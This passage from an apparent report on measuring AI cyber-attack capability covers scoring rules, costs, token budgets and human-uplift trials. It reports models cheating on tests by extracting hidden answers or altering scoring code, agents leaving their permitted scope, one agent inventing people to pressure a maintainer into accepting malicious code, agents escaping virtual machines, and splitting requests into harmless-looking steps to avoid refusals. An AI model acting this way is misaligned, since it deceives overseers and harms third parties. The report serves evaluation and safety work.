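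q is also uncertain. Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so with a = 0.5 the bound could be from 3 to 33 points.

The assumption about interventions is more doubtful for novices, who often made the models' answers worse in the biology study by Zhang and colleagues. An operator who caused one in ten of the otherwise successful runs to fail would lower q only from 0.30 to 0.27, but one who caused half of them to fail would halve the bound.

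### Hours and dollars

For a skilled attacker, AI may help mainly by making an attack cheaper rather than more likely to succeed. Testers can estimate the saving by comparing the cost of an expert's time with the price of running the model. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, the expert's 20 hours on The Last Ones would cost $2,000. AISI put the price of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

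Those figures suggest that Opus 4.6 is more than 20 times cheaper than the expert, but the comparison is wrong because Opus 4.6 did not finish the attack. An attacker who needs the whole attack to succeed should care about the

cost per success = cost per run ÷ success rate.

A model that cost $85 a run and finished 30% of the time would cost about $283 per success, or about a seventh of the expert's cost if he always succeeded. Cost per success can't be calculated for a model that never finishes, however little each run costs.

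AISI compared the cost of each pair of models only on tasks that both solved every time. This removes the effect of failed attempts, but it also excludes harder tasks, where a more expensive model might be worth its price. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a separate comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI used advertised prices and ran the open-weight models through other providers, so an attacker might pay more or less.

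Cost comparisons are incomplete on both sides. The price of a run excludes the scaffold, the foothold and the effort of getting past safeguards. Counting only the expert's 20 hours leaves out the years spent learning the skill and the difficulty of finding an expert willing to commit a crime. For a person who can't find such an expert at any price, the dollar savings mean little, and the change in his chance of success is the better measure.

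Neither figure includes the risk of being caught, which may matter far more to an attacker than $85. A failed attempt might alert the target and make the next one harder, so ten cheap runs against one company may not be worth ten times as much as one. But the cost of a single attack also doesn't reflect the advantage of running many agents in parallel.

### Turning benchmark scores into estimates of risk

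SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried to connect test scores with how much harm attackers might cause. Its first attempt covered only one stage of an attack on a large company, in which a criminal group develops and deploys malicious software. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) began with professional forecasters' estimate of a 25% chance of success without AI.

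They then chose five capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench, ordered by how long the fastest human team had taken to solve them, from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, cybersecurity experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that task were the hardest the model could reliably solve. The average estimate was 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

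The experts estimated the chance of success for a group that already had access to the model's full capabilities. They did not estimate the chance of getting that access, which is part of *a* in the bound above. Their estimated uplift of 5 to 10 percentage points for the models of the time therefore applies only to attackers who had already overcome any safeguards.

In this small pilot study, seven experts answered every question, with about 15 minutes for each task. They disagreed widely. The researchers excluded two experts' responses because those two had misunderstood the question.

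SaferAI later built nine models of complete attacks, ranging from fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the expected damage per year from four factors. In simplified form,

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success.

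They calculate P(success) stage by stage, as in the earlier formula for an attack chain. Each factor can change with the model's score on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Unlike a completion rate, this method shows how moderate increases in several factors multiply. If AI led to 50% more attackers, each making 50% more attempts with a success rate of 15% instead of 10%, expected damage would more than triple even if the harm per success stayed the same.

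The baseline is a world in which attackers get no significant benefit from AI. The researchers built it mainly from case studies and statistics on past attacks, many of them two or three years old, and had an expert review each model. They argue that AI was of little use to attackers then because GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024. Since it did solve some tasks, the baseline may already include a little help from AI.

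Murray and colleagues considered 24 cyber benchmarks before choosing these two. They rejected most of the others, often because they were multiple-choice or graded by a language model. Neither chosen benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which several of the attacks require. For those stages, the experts had to infer what a model could do from its performance on technical tasks.

The models rely on expert judgement almost throughout. A benchmark score is an objective measurement, but no data link it to an attacker's success rate, so people had to estimate the link. The researchers approached 43 experts. Nine took part, and they provided estimates for only one of the nine attacks, a ransomware attack on a small company. That attack alone required up to 50 estimates from each expert. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it, probably because they had overlooked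 the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

For the other eight attacks, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different imaginary experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the attack that both groups assessed, Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the quantities are multiplied together, halving all three would reduce the expected damage to an eighth. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times Claude's.

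Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine attacks. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right because the results depend heavily on who provides the estimates. Their models are more useful for finding where experts disagree. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and neither an agent test nor a human trial would show how many attackers there will be or how often they will try.

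*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats (2026)* also uses Bayesian networks, as SaferAI does, to represent how the parts of a risk depend on each other. Its catalogue of possible evidence includes Cybench and SecQA, a set of more than 2,000 multiple-choice questions. A modeller who used SecQA would need experts to judge what a person could do with the answers. Cybench has the agent carry out tasks, so the experts have less to guess about its ability to act, but they still have to estimate how often an attacker using the agent would succeed.

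## What counts as success

The lower bound on uplift depends on the agent's completion rate, so testers have to decide what counts as a completion. Suppose an agent breaks into a company's network to steal a confidential file, reaches the machine that holds it, and runs out of tokens before copying the file out. If the testers asked for a string hidden on that machine, the agent succeeds. If they score each step, it gets most of the points. If they ask only whether the file left the network, it fails and scores the same as an agent that never got past the first machine.

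Knowledge tests, human trials and agent tests use at least six criteria between them:

| Criterion | What earns credit | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Knowing a fact or working it out | Whether anyone could act on it |
| Expert's grade of a plan | A complete and plausible plan | Whether the plan would work |
| Participant's finished task | Work that a person completed | How far the others got |
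| Captured flag | Getting the hidden string | How the agent got it, and what it could do next |
| Steps completed | Progress along the route the designers expected | Whether the agent can finish, and routes nobody foresaw |
| Final objective reached | Getting through every necessary stage | How close the failed runs came |

An expert who grades a plan can notice that two correct steps don't fit together, which a tester who scores separate answers would miss. But neither finds out whether someone could do the work. A trial that requires a finished task does test this, but it treats very different failures alike. Aguirre and colleagues counted completions of whole attack chains in their RAND trial. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, so a participant who was one step from the end scored the same as one who gave up in the first hour.

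Testers have to set rules even for a captured flag, which seems the most clear-cut criterion. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes 400 attempts at the 40 Cybench tasks in which agents could submit as many strings as they liked. An agent that submitted nine wrong strings before the right one would have scored as well as an agent that got it first time. That rule is fair if the attacker can check what he has stolen at leisure, but lenient if he gets only a few guesses.

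Whether a half-finished run is reassuring also depends on the test. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests that government AI institutes and similar bodies from several countries ran together. One set tested whether agents would refuse to commit fraud. An agent failed if it carried out part or all of a malicious request. In a capability test, an agent that got only partway would usually count as having failed to carry out the attack, which sounds reassuring.

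### Steps completed and attacks finished

Developers and journalists often report the average number of steps an agent completed, because it shows progress long before any agent reaches the end. The average can be a poor guide to how often the agent finishes. If each of 32 steps has the same chance p and the steps are independent, the agent finishes with probability p³². The average number of steps it completes is

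p + p² + p³ + … + p³²

because it completes the third step, for example, only if it gets through the first three.

| Chance at each step | Average steps completed | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 97% | 20.1 | 38% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

From 97% to 99%, the average rises by about a third while the completion rate nearly doubles. Someone who tracked only the average would underestimate how much more useful the agent had become to an operator who can't finish the attack himself.

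Two agents can average the same number of steps but have very different completion rates. On a 32-step attack, an agent that stops after step 16 in every run averages 16 steps and never completes the attack. An agent that completes the attack in half its runs and fails at the first step in the rest has the same average.

Real agents depart from this arithmetic in several ways. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. If the steps were independent and equally hard, an agent with that average would finish about one run in five, but AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. This is probably because some steps are much harder than others, so weaker agents tend to get stuck in the same places. A chain with 31 steps at a 99.9% success rate and one at 40% has a completion rate of about 39%, almost the same as a chain with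 every step at 97%. But a new model that mastered the one hard step would finish 97% of its runs, and that jump would be hard to predict from the average over older models.

The outcomes of the steps also share causes. An agent that understands the network's layout early on will probably do better at every later step, and one that misreads it will probably do worse. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of success at each step in half of its runs and a 95% chance in the other half. The average is 97%, but the agent finishes about 46% of its runs, compared with 38% if the chance were 97% at every step in every run.

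Recovery can matter more than either of these. An agent with a 90% chance of success at each step would finish only 3% of its runs if every failure were final. If it could retry each failed step once, with an independent 90% chance, its success rate per step would rise to 99% and it would finish 72% of its runs. If the agent tends to repeat its mistakes, so that a retry works only half the time, the rate per step would be 95% and it would finish 19%.

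Agents sometimes repeat their mistakes. Seah and colleagues found that one of their two unnamed models made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row in 12.4% of attempts, and the other did so in 28.9%. The newest models seem better at avoiding this. Help Net Security reports that the two Astra models built or repaired tools as they worked through the Zero Energy test.

For execution uplift, the completion rate should be the main result, but the furthest step each run reached is also useful to report. A developer can use it to judge how near the next model might be to finishing, and which stage a skilled operator would have to do himself. Counting steps requires a predefined path, though. Irregular doesn't set one in FrontierCyber, so its testers can't say that an agent has completed 20 steps out of 32.

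### One success or success every time

An agent can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on another with nothing changed. Seah and colleagues gave each of their two models ten attempts at every task in InterCode, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. One model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and the other did so on 39. On those tasks, the result of a single attempt would have depended partly on chance.

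If an agent succeeds with probability p and its attempts are independent, then

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

P(success in all k attempts) = pᵏ

Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds every time. If an agent has a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt, then over ten attempts its pass@k is 97% and its pass^k is about six in a million. A claim that an agent "solved" a task therefore means little without the number of attempts.

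The figure that matters depends on the attacker. An extortionist who will take any victim can send agents against 100 companies. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, he has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. With the same agent, a spy who wants one company's file, and expects a failed attempt to put the company on guard, has only a 5% chance. A saboteur who must disable three systems on the same night needs all three attempts to succeed. His chance is about 73% with an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, and about one in 8,000 with an agent that succeeds 5% of the time.

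Repeated attempts help less if they fail for the same reason. An agent with a 50% success rate across a suite might have an even chance of solving each task, in which case ten attempts would solve nearly all of them. Or it might always solve the same half of the tasks and never the rest, so more attempts would add nothing. Readers can distinguish these cases only if testers publish results for each task.

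#### How much ten runs can show

Most cyber ranges have results from a dozen runs or fewer, so chance has a large effect on them. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of true success rates that fit a result. For s successes in n attempts, with p̂ = s ÷ n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

| Result | Example | 95% Wilson interval |
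|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Any agent that fails ten times | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | Its later checkpoint | 31% to 83% |
| 12 of 12 | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 76% to 100% |

The 7% to 65% range used earlier to bound uplift comes from a more cautious method, the Clopper–Pearson interval. With either method, the first Mythos Preview result could have come from an agent that usually fails or one that usually succeeds.

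This uncertainty matters more to an attacker with only one chance than to an opportunist who can keep trying. The Wilson interval for 3 successes in 10 runs goes from 11% to 60%. An attacker with one chance might abandon the plan at 11% but go ahead at 60%. Over ten independent attempts, an agent with an 11% success rate would still succeed at least once 69% of the time, and one with a 60% rate almost always would, so either rate would suit an opportunist.

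GPT-6.2 Astra would have to succeed 73 times in a row for the lower limit on its success rate to reach 95%. Those runs would cost about $12,000 at $168 each, the median cost on Zero Energy. A tester who wants to rule out a success rate above 5% would likewise need 73 failures without a success. Even a rate below 5% would still interest an attacker who can try hundreds of companies.

### When the budget runs out

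Caps on tokens or turns keep tests affordable and comparable. These caps used to make little difference to results, because models soon lost track of what they were doing. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, this began to change with models released in November 2025. AISI gave recent models 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular gave them 1,000 turns. They found that these models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical ones, while older models gained less.

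Models completed about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. A tester who had stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability, even though the failures would have reflected the token limit.

As on its cyber ranges, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. It gives the example of a model whose success rate might rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a safety threshold. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add about 5.4 percentage points. Gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. A low cap can therefore understate what a model can do, but reaching high success rates on hard tasks by raising the cap would take very large budgets.

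AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. An attacker could easily afford a run at that price. Evaluators have to spend more because they need to run many tasks and repeat each one several times.

It is harder to say how long an attacker would let an agent run. Irregular proposes comparing the cost per success at different budgets. With a very low budget, there are almost no successes, so each one is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker with many possible victims would stop near the budget where cost per success is lowest, while a state that wanted one specific network might keep paying well past it. Testing only up to that budget would underestimate what the state could do.

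Agents that fail after reaching the token cap haven't necessarily failed because of it. One of Seah and colleagues' models used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the budget barely improved its success rate. The other model usually ended its attempts early and reached the cap in only 19% of failures. Neither gained much beyond 1 million tokens. Seah and colleagues don't name the models, but AISI describes the same pattern in most models before November 2025.

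The two findings are compatible, and together they suggest plotting success against tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the token cap, the score is a lower bound. AISI warns that its samples are too small to pin down exact success rates and that it can't fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. It also warns that the pattern may not hold for all software tasks, given METR's results.

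Removing a cap can also prevent a reliable measurement. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that without the cap on AISI's time-horizon tasks, the best models would succeed too often for AISI to calculate a reliable horizon.

### Cheating and unintended routes

An agent can also succeed in a way the testers didn't want. METR (2026) calls it cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. In one software task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In others, it used interim submissions to learn about the hidden tests used to score its work.

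METR normally counts such attempts as failures. It also worked out what would happen under two other rules:

| How METR scores cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the suite's reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and the difference depends entirely on the scoring rule. At the 4.2-month doubling time that AISI calculated from METR's tasks, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

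Discarding the attempts in which a model cheats can bias its score. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks properly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. Its score is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% (40 of 70) if the testers discard those attempts. The 57% would be fair if the model cheated at random. If it cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve properly, discarding those attempts removes the hardest tasks from the test. METR found that discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

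METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research, but based this on the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI. It also points out that how often a model cheats can depend on the wording of prompts and task instructions as well as on the model itself.

RAND's retest produced a different kind of shortcut. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model use the progress that a different model had already made against the same target, which saved it time and money. This is a measurement flaw because the second model's success is weaker evidence of what it could have done from scratch, and the cost of under $20 for all the challenges reflects savings that a lone attacker might not get. Restoring the target to its original state before each run would have prevented this carryover.

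Sperisen and colleagues see the unplanned run as a warning about real attacks that a tidier experiment would have hidden. If a company only partly repairs its systems after a break-in, an agent may find what the last intruder left and get in faster and more cheaply. It would also be harder to work out who had done what.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a test exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so a success should be judged by whether it would survive a small change in the scaffold, the environment or the model. They reject what they call the "a win is a win" objection, which is the general argument for counting unintended routes. It holds that attackers have no rules to follow, so an agent that finds a route the designers overlooked has done what a good intruder does.

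Their reply is right about shortcuts that exist only because there is a test. No real company keeps the answer to an attack in a scoring file, so an agent that reads one is no closer to carrying out a real attack. The reply is less convincing for a leftover foothold or for the router error in Zero Energy, because real networks have many such openings. Whether a shortcut counts as success should depend on whether the attacker's target could plausibly contain the same opening.

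In cyber tests, an agent sometimes breaks into the scoring system instead of carrying out the intended attack. It has used a weakness that no real target would have, but it has also shown skill at breaking into systems, which the test is meant to measure. Scoring the run as either a success or a failure would therefore be misleading. The best remedy is to fix the weakness and run the test again. If the agent still succeeds, the new run can be counted as a success. If rerunning is too expensive, testers can publish two scores, one counting such runs as successes and one counting them as failures, as METR did.

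Scope rules raise the same problem. OpenAI describes an AISI exercise in which agents had to get through three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The instructions listed which networks the agents could attack and which systems were off limits. AISI identified 19 events in which models went outside this scope, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. A criminal would not set such limits, so staying within them isn't part of attack capability. But going outside them is a serious failure of control, and a score based on the final flag would not reveal it.

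### Reading the logs

Testers can't apply any of these rules unless they know what the agent did. Kirgis and colleagues therefore want testers to analyse the logs, which record everything an agent received, did and produced, and not just whether it passed. The researchers read hundreds of logs and collected cases from other evaluators in which the pass rate was too high or too low.

Some scores were too high because agents had found the answers to capture-the-flag challenges in online blogs or altered the scoring code to report success. Other scores were too low because of tool-use errors, which accounted for half or more of the failed tasks in some tests, or scoring bugs, one of which lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on a set of software tasks by 16%.

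Kirgis and colleagues' example is a customer-service test, τ-Bench Airline, so it applies to attacks only by analogy. They examined the logs of 13 models and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had answers that contradicted the airline's stated policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. Removing those tasks raised the average pass∧5 score (the chance of succeeding in all five of five attempts) from 20.8% to 40.0%.

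The score rose because removing the faulty tasks halved the number of tasks but barely changed the number of successes. A score of 20.8% on 50 tasks is equivalent to about 10.4 successes, and 40.0% on 25 tasks to 10. The models had hardly ever passed the faulty tasks five times in a row. Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, which makes it easier to find errors that lower scores than errors that raise them, so the corrected figure may be somewhat too high.

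Cyber tests contain similar faults. When Dubois and colleagues saw unexpectedly low scores on capture-the-flag tasks, they read some of the failed attempts and found that agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. The scoring had counted these refusals as inability. A search for phrases such as "sorry" missed many of them because models word refusals in many ways. Misuse assessments need to separate refusal from inability because an attacker may be able to talk a model out of refusing, which wouldn't help him if the model lacked the skill.

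In the InterCode attempts that Seah and colleagues examined, an automated scan flagged problems with internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks and very few of the easy ones. The hard tasks may have been hard partly because the agents couldn't reach something they needed. If so, failing them is only weak evidence that the agents lacked skill.

Logs can also reveal successes that came too easily. Dubois and colleagues suggest checking runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, and models that solve hard tasks but fail easier ones. But a short run is only a reason to look more closely. In Seah and colleagues' baseline tests, successful attempts averaged 28 messages and failed ones 133, because an agent stops once it has solved the task.

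Kirgis and colleagues advise testers who read logs to decide what they are looking for, make sure the record is complete, have people check an AI judge's labels, and then compare how often a behaviour occurs in passes and in failures. For instance, if nearly all the attempted shortcuts are in failed runs, they haven't inflated the score.

This may just move the problem up a level, since a language model has to grade records that are too long for people to read. But Kirgis and colleagues argue that spotting a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than spending the same money on extra runs. Close reading does seem the better use of money when a test has an unexpected result or a suspected shortcut. This is less clear for a range with only ten runs, where testers need both more runs and a better understanding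 of the ones they have.

They also want developers to release logs by default, with controlled access where necessary. The controls would have to be strict for cyber tests, because someone could repeat a successful attack by following its complete log.

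## How much help the agent or the person is given

An agent that finds its own way through a network has done more than one that followed a plan written by the network's designer, even if both come back with the same file. The assistance level is how much a human, or the test's designers, contribute to a run through hints, tools, access or steering. The guidance an agent receives can be placed on a rough scale:

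| Level | What the agent gets | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | The objective | Plan the attack and carry out every stage |
| Hints | A rough plan, or a pointer to the weak place | Fill in the plan and carry it out |
| Subtasks | An ordered series of smaller goals | Carry out each one, with little planning |
| Partial solution | Working code for some of the stages | Complete the missing parts |
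| Live steering | An expert who watches and corrects it | Whatever the expert leaves to it |

The order is only approximate. A hint that reveals the one hard step may help more than a list of ten easy subtasks, and an expert who steers a run might type one sentence or do half the attack.

Cybench had a guided mode in which the agent answered a sequence of questions that led towards the flag. With guidance, GPT-4o solved seven tasks instead of five, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved six instead of seven. Differences this small may be due to chance, but a model could also do worse because the questions lead it to an approach it handles badly.

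Google DeepMind tried in 2024 to put a number on expert help, by estimating how many bits of information an expert would have to supply for an agent to finish a task. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. If an expert picks one of N actions that the agent proposes, and does this at k points in the run, the help comes to

k × log₂N bits.

An expert who makes three choices for the agent, each among eight actions, supplies 9 bits of help. If only one sequence of choices works, and the agent would otherwise choose at random, its chance of success without the expert is 2⁻⁹, or 1 in 512. This suggests when an attacker could replace an expert by running the agent repeatedly. An agent that lacks 2 bits of help would need about four attempts on average, while one that lacks 30 bits would need about a billion. However, the measure ignores how much skill each choice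 takes, so a bit that anyone could supply by reading an error message counts the same as one that only a specialist could supply.

OpenAI used a simpler scheme in its 2025 cyber-range tests. It ran models with only the goal, with a rough plan as a hint, and with partly completed solver code. Graded help is useful when models rarely finish a range unaided, because if they all score zero, you can't tell which is closest to finishing. The best models now need less help. Both Astra models solved AISI's Zero Energy range with only the objective.

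### Help in the starting conditions

A prompt that contains only a goal can still come with a great deal of help. The designers choose where the agent starts, what software it has and which safeguards are on, and each choice does some of the attacker's work in advance:

| Setting | Work it removes | Attacker it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Start outside the network, with no login | None | An outsider who has to break in |
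| Foothold without a login | Getting in | Someone who has bought access from another criminal |
| An ordinary user's account | Getting in and getting a login | A dishonest employee, or someone who has taken over an employee's account |
| Security tools already installed | Choosing software and making it work | A practised intruder, or a novice with a ready-made kit |
| A description of the flaw | Finding it | Someone who reads public warnings and reaches victims before they update |
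| Open internet access | Working without reference material or new tools | Almost any real attacker |
| Safeguards off | Getting past refusals and monitoring | Someone running an equally capable open-weight model |

CVE-Bench, the 2025 suite of known flaws in web applications, can be run with or without giving the agent a description of the flaw. A high score with the description suggests danger to organisations that are slow to install updates. If the agent scores highly without it, even organisations that install every update promptly may be at risk, because the agent might find a flaw that no update yet fixes.

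A completion rate from a test with a foothold, a full set of tools and no safeguards applies only to an attacker who has all three advantages. If an attacker had an even chance of obtaining each one, independently of the others, the probability of having all three would be one in eight. This probability is the *a* in the earlier lower bound on uplift, and it shrinks quickly as designers give the agent more help. Designers can also give help by accident, as AISI did when a router error gave agents access to Zero Energy's internal systems.

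### Internet access

AISI has sometimes given agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how this went wrong in July 2026. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions directed at real people and organisations. These appear to be the out-of-scope events that OpenAI also described. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

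In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but a human reviewer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says some attempts came close to succeeding and were stopped by human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

The agents were trying to solve the range, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. AISI thinks the range's difficulty contributed to their behavior. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But the mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also left the permitted scope in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. AISI could not say when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world.

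The incident also made the test a less reliable measurement, because some runs had help from earlier ones. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. Testers can restore a range's virtual machines between runs, but that doesn't remove what an agent has left on a public website. Similarly, one model in RAND's retest built on another's progress.

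AISI stopped the runs within an hour of discovering the problem and later paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October it said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. It had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring of runs, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. Internet access had previously been the default for this kind of test, but AISI had decided that staff would have to justify it for each evaluation.

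OpenAI went further and restarted frontier training on the same day with no connection to the live internet, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It also considers a connection unnecessary for most evaluation, and its agents instead use an "offline world" of stored web pages. But disconnecting agents does not by itself contain them. OpenAI's own test agents found flaws that let them out of their virtual machines, though the company says it has fixed those flaws. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials. These precautions are sensible, but a login that expires halfway through a 40-hour run could lower the agent's score, so testers should report such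 limits.

An offline agent can't look up the manual for unfamiliar software, download a tool it lacks or gather information about a company's employees. Saved web pages can replace some of this if the testers foresee what the agent will need. They can't replace a person who answers messages, so an offline range leaves out attacks that depend on deceiving someone, unless the testers recruit volunteers or simulate the staff. But keeping the agent offline also stops it from finding published solutions to the challenge, which have inflated scores in other tests.

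For these reasons, an offline success is easier to interpret than an offline failure. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that it ran Zero Energy with the internet off, and both Astra models still finished it in every completed run. They evidently didn't need internet access, though it might have saved them time. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are more ambiguous, since it might have got further with reference material.

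### What people get in a human trial

Researchers who run human trials also decide how much help to give participants, and this can determine whether they find any uplift. The choice between a chatbot and an agent probably matters most, but participants also need to know how to use the tool. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial included four hours of training, so its participants represent attackers who have made some effort to learn. Without training, participants represent attackers who have never used a chatbot before, and there may not be many of them.

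*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes a case with more preparation. It followed a single student who had never tried hacking and was new to the agent software she used. Over almost a year, she set up the software, practised on tasks from one competition and attempted five from another. Schachner and Wachter concluded that the software made it easier to start by giving her an overview and some structure. She was one of the two authors and had about six years' experience of working with computer systems, so her case is weak evidence of what a complete beginner could do in an afternoon.

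The time limit has a less obvious effect, because it can turn a gain in speed into a gain in completion, or hide it. Suppose AI makes a novice 2.2 times faster, as RAND's trial tentatively suggested, and every trial lasts eight hours:

| Time needed without AI | Time needed with AI | Result of an eight-hour trial |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2.7 hours | Both finish, so no uplift in completion |
| 12 hours | 5.5 hours | Only the person with AI finishes |
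| 30 hours | 13.6 hours | Neither finishes, so no uplift in completion |

The help is equally good in every row. A trial that lasted two days would find no uplift in completion, because everyone would finish. Researchers can partly avoid this by recording when each person completes each stage and publishing results for several cut-off times.

Safeguards also affect how much help a person gets, and how much they block depends on how the person asks. Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, built a benchmark of eight attack tasks that a low-skilled opportunist (a "script kiddie") might try, and split each task into harmless-looking steps. They tested 10 models from mid-2025 or earlier. The models rarely refused a step, even when they recognised the safety concern in a separate evaluation. A refusal rate based on whole requests may therefore overstate the protection against someone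 who asks for one step at a time.

Che and colleagues also ran a study in which 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks. Those who had model-written code got 0.88 of a step further on average than those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). They completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which compared the groups task by task, estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it. The confidence interval of 46% to 72% includes 50%, which would mean the code had no effect.

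Among people who worked under both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. That fits the idea that weaker attackers gain most, but some of it could be regression to the mean. If Che and colleagues ranked people by their scores without the code, some of the low scorers had performed below their usual level and would have improved anyway.

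The benchmark provides hidden help because it divides the attack into steps that experts have checked for feasibility. An opportunist would have to divide the attack up himself, and someone who can do that well already understands how it works. He could ask another model to do it, but he would have to reveal the goal to that model, which might refuse. The result is therefore strong evidence about how models respond to innocent-looking fragments, but weaker evidence about what a novice could assemble from them.

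### Mixed teams

Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, has published data from two large competitions in which some teams used agents. In one, NeuroGrid (November 2025), people supervised the agents. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the one team that solved all 36 challenges was human-only, while the best AI team solved 32. But the best AI teams worked three to four times faster. The article also reports that, across all teams that solved at least one challenge, those with AI were slightly slower on average, so the speed gain may have depended on having skilled people in charge.

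In Hack The Box's 2026 competition, 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100 had an agent. Accounts that teams had designated as agents made up 2.7% of all accounts and earned 4.6% of the points. Hack The Box doesn't claim that agents put those teams near the top, and the data couldn't show that, because teams chose whether to use an agent and strong teams may adopt new tools earlier. The points also don't separate the agent's work from that of the person who told it what to try. The count may miss people who consulted a chatbot while competing from their own accounts.

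AISI made a more useful comparison when it tried several levels of human involvement against the same target. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, it describes a two-week exercise on a staging copy of its own research platform, a separate version that held no real data. The imagined attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data. AISI tried three methods:

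- A coding agent reviewed the platform's source code, which took the least effort to set up.
- An autonomous agent worked on the running system with a set goal.
- A security researcher steered a model, approved each action before it ran, and followed the best leads by hand.

The autonomous agent and the steered model both found the same serious weakness, which AISI had not known about. Exploiting it required a chain of five steps that AISI's engineers considered unintuitive. One model found it for under £150 in tokens. Finding the hardest known route therefore didn't require live steering by a specialist. Steering may still have made success more likely or quicker, but AISI doesn't give success rates for the two methods.

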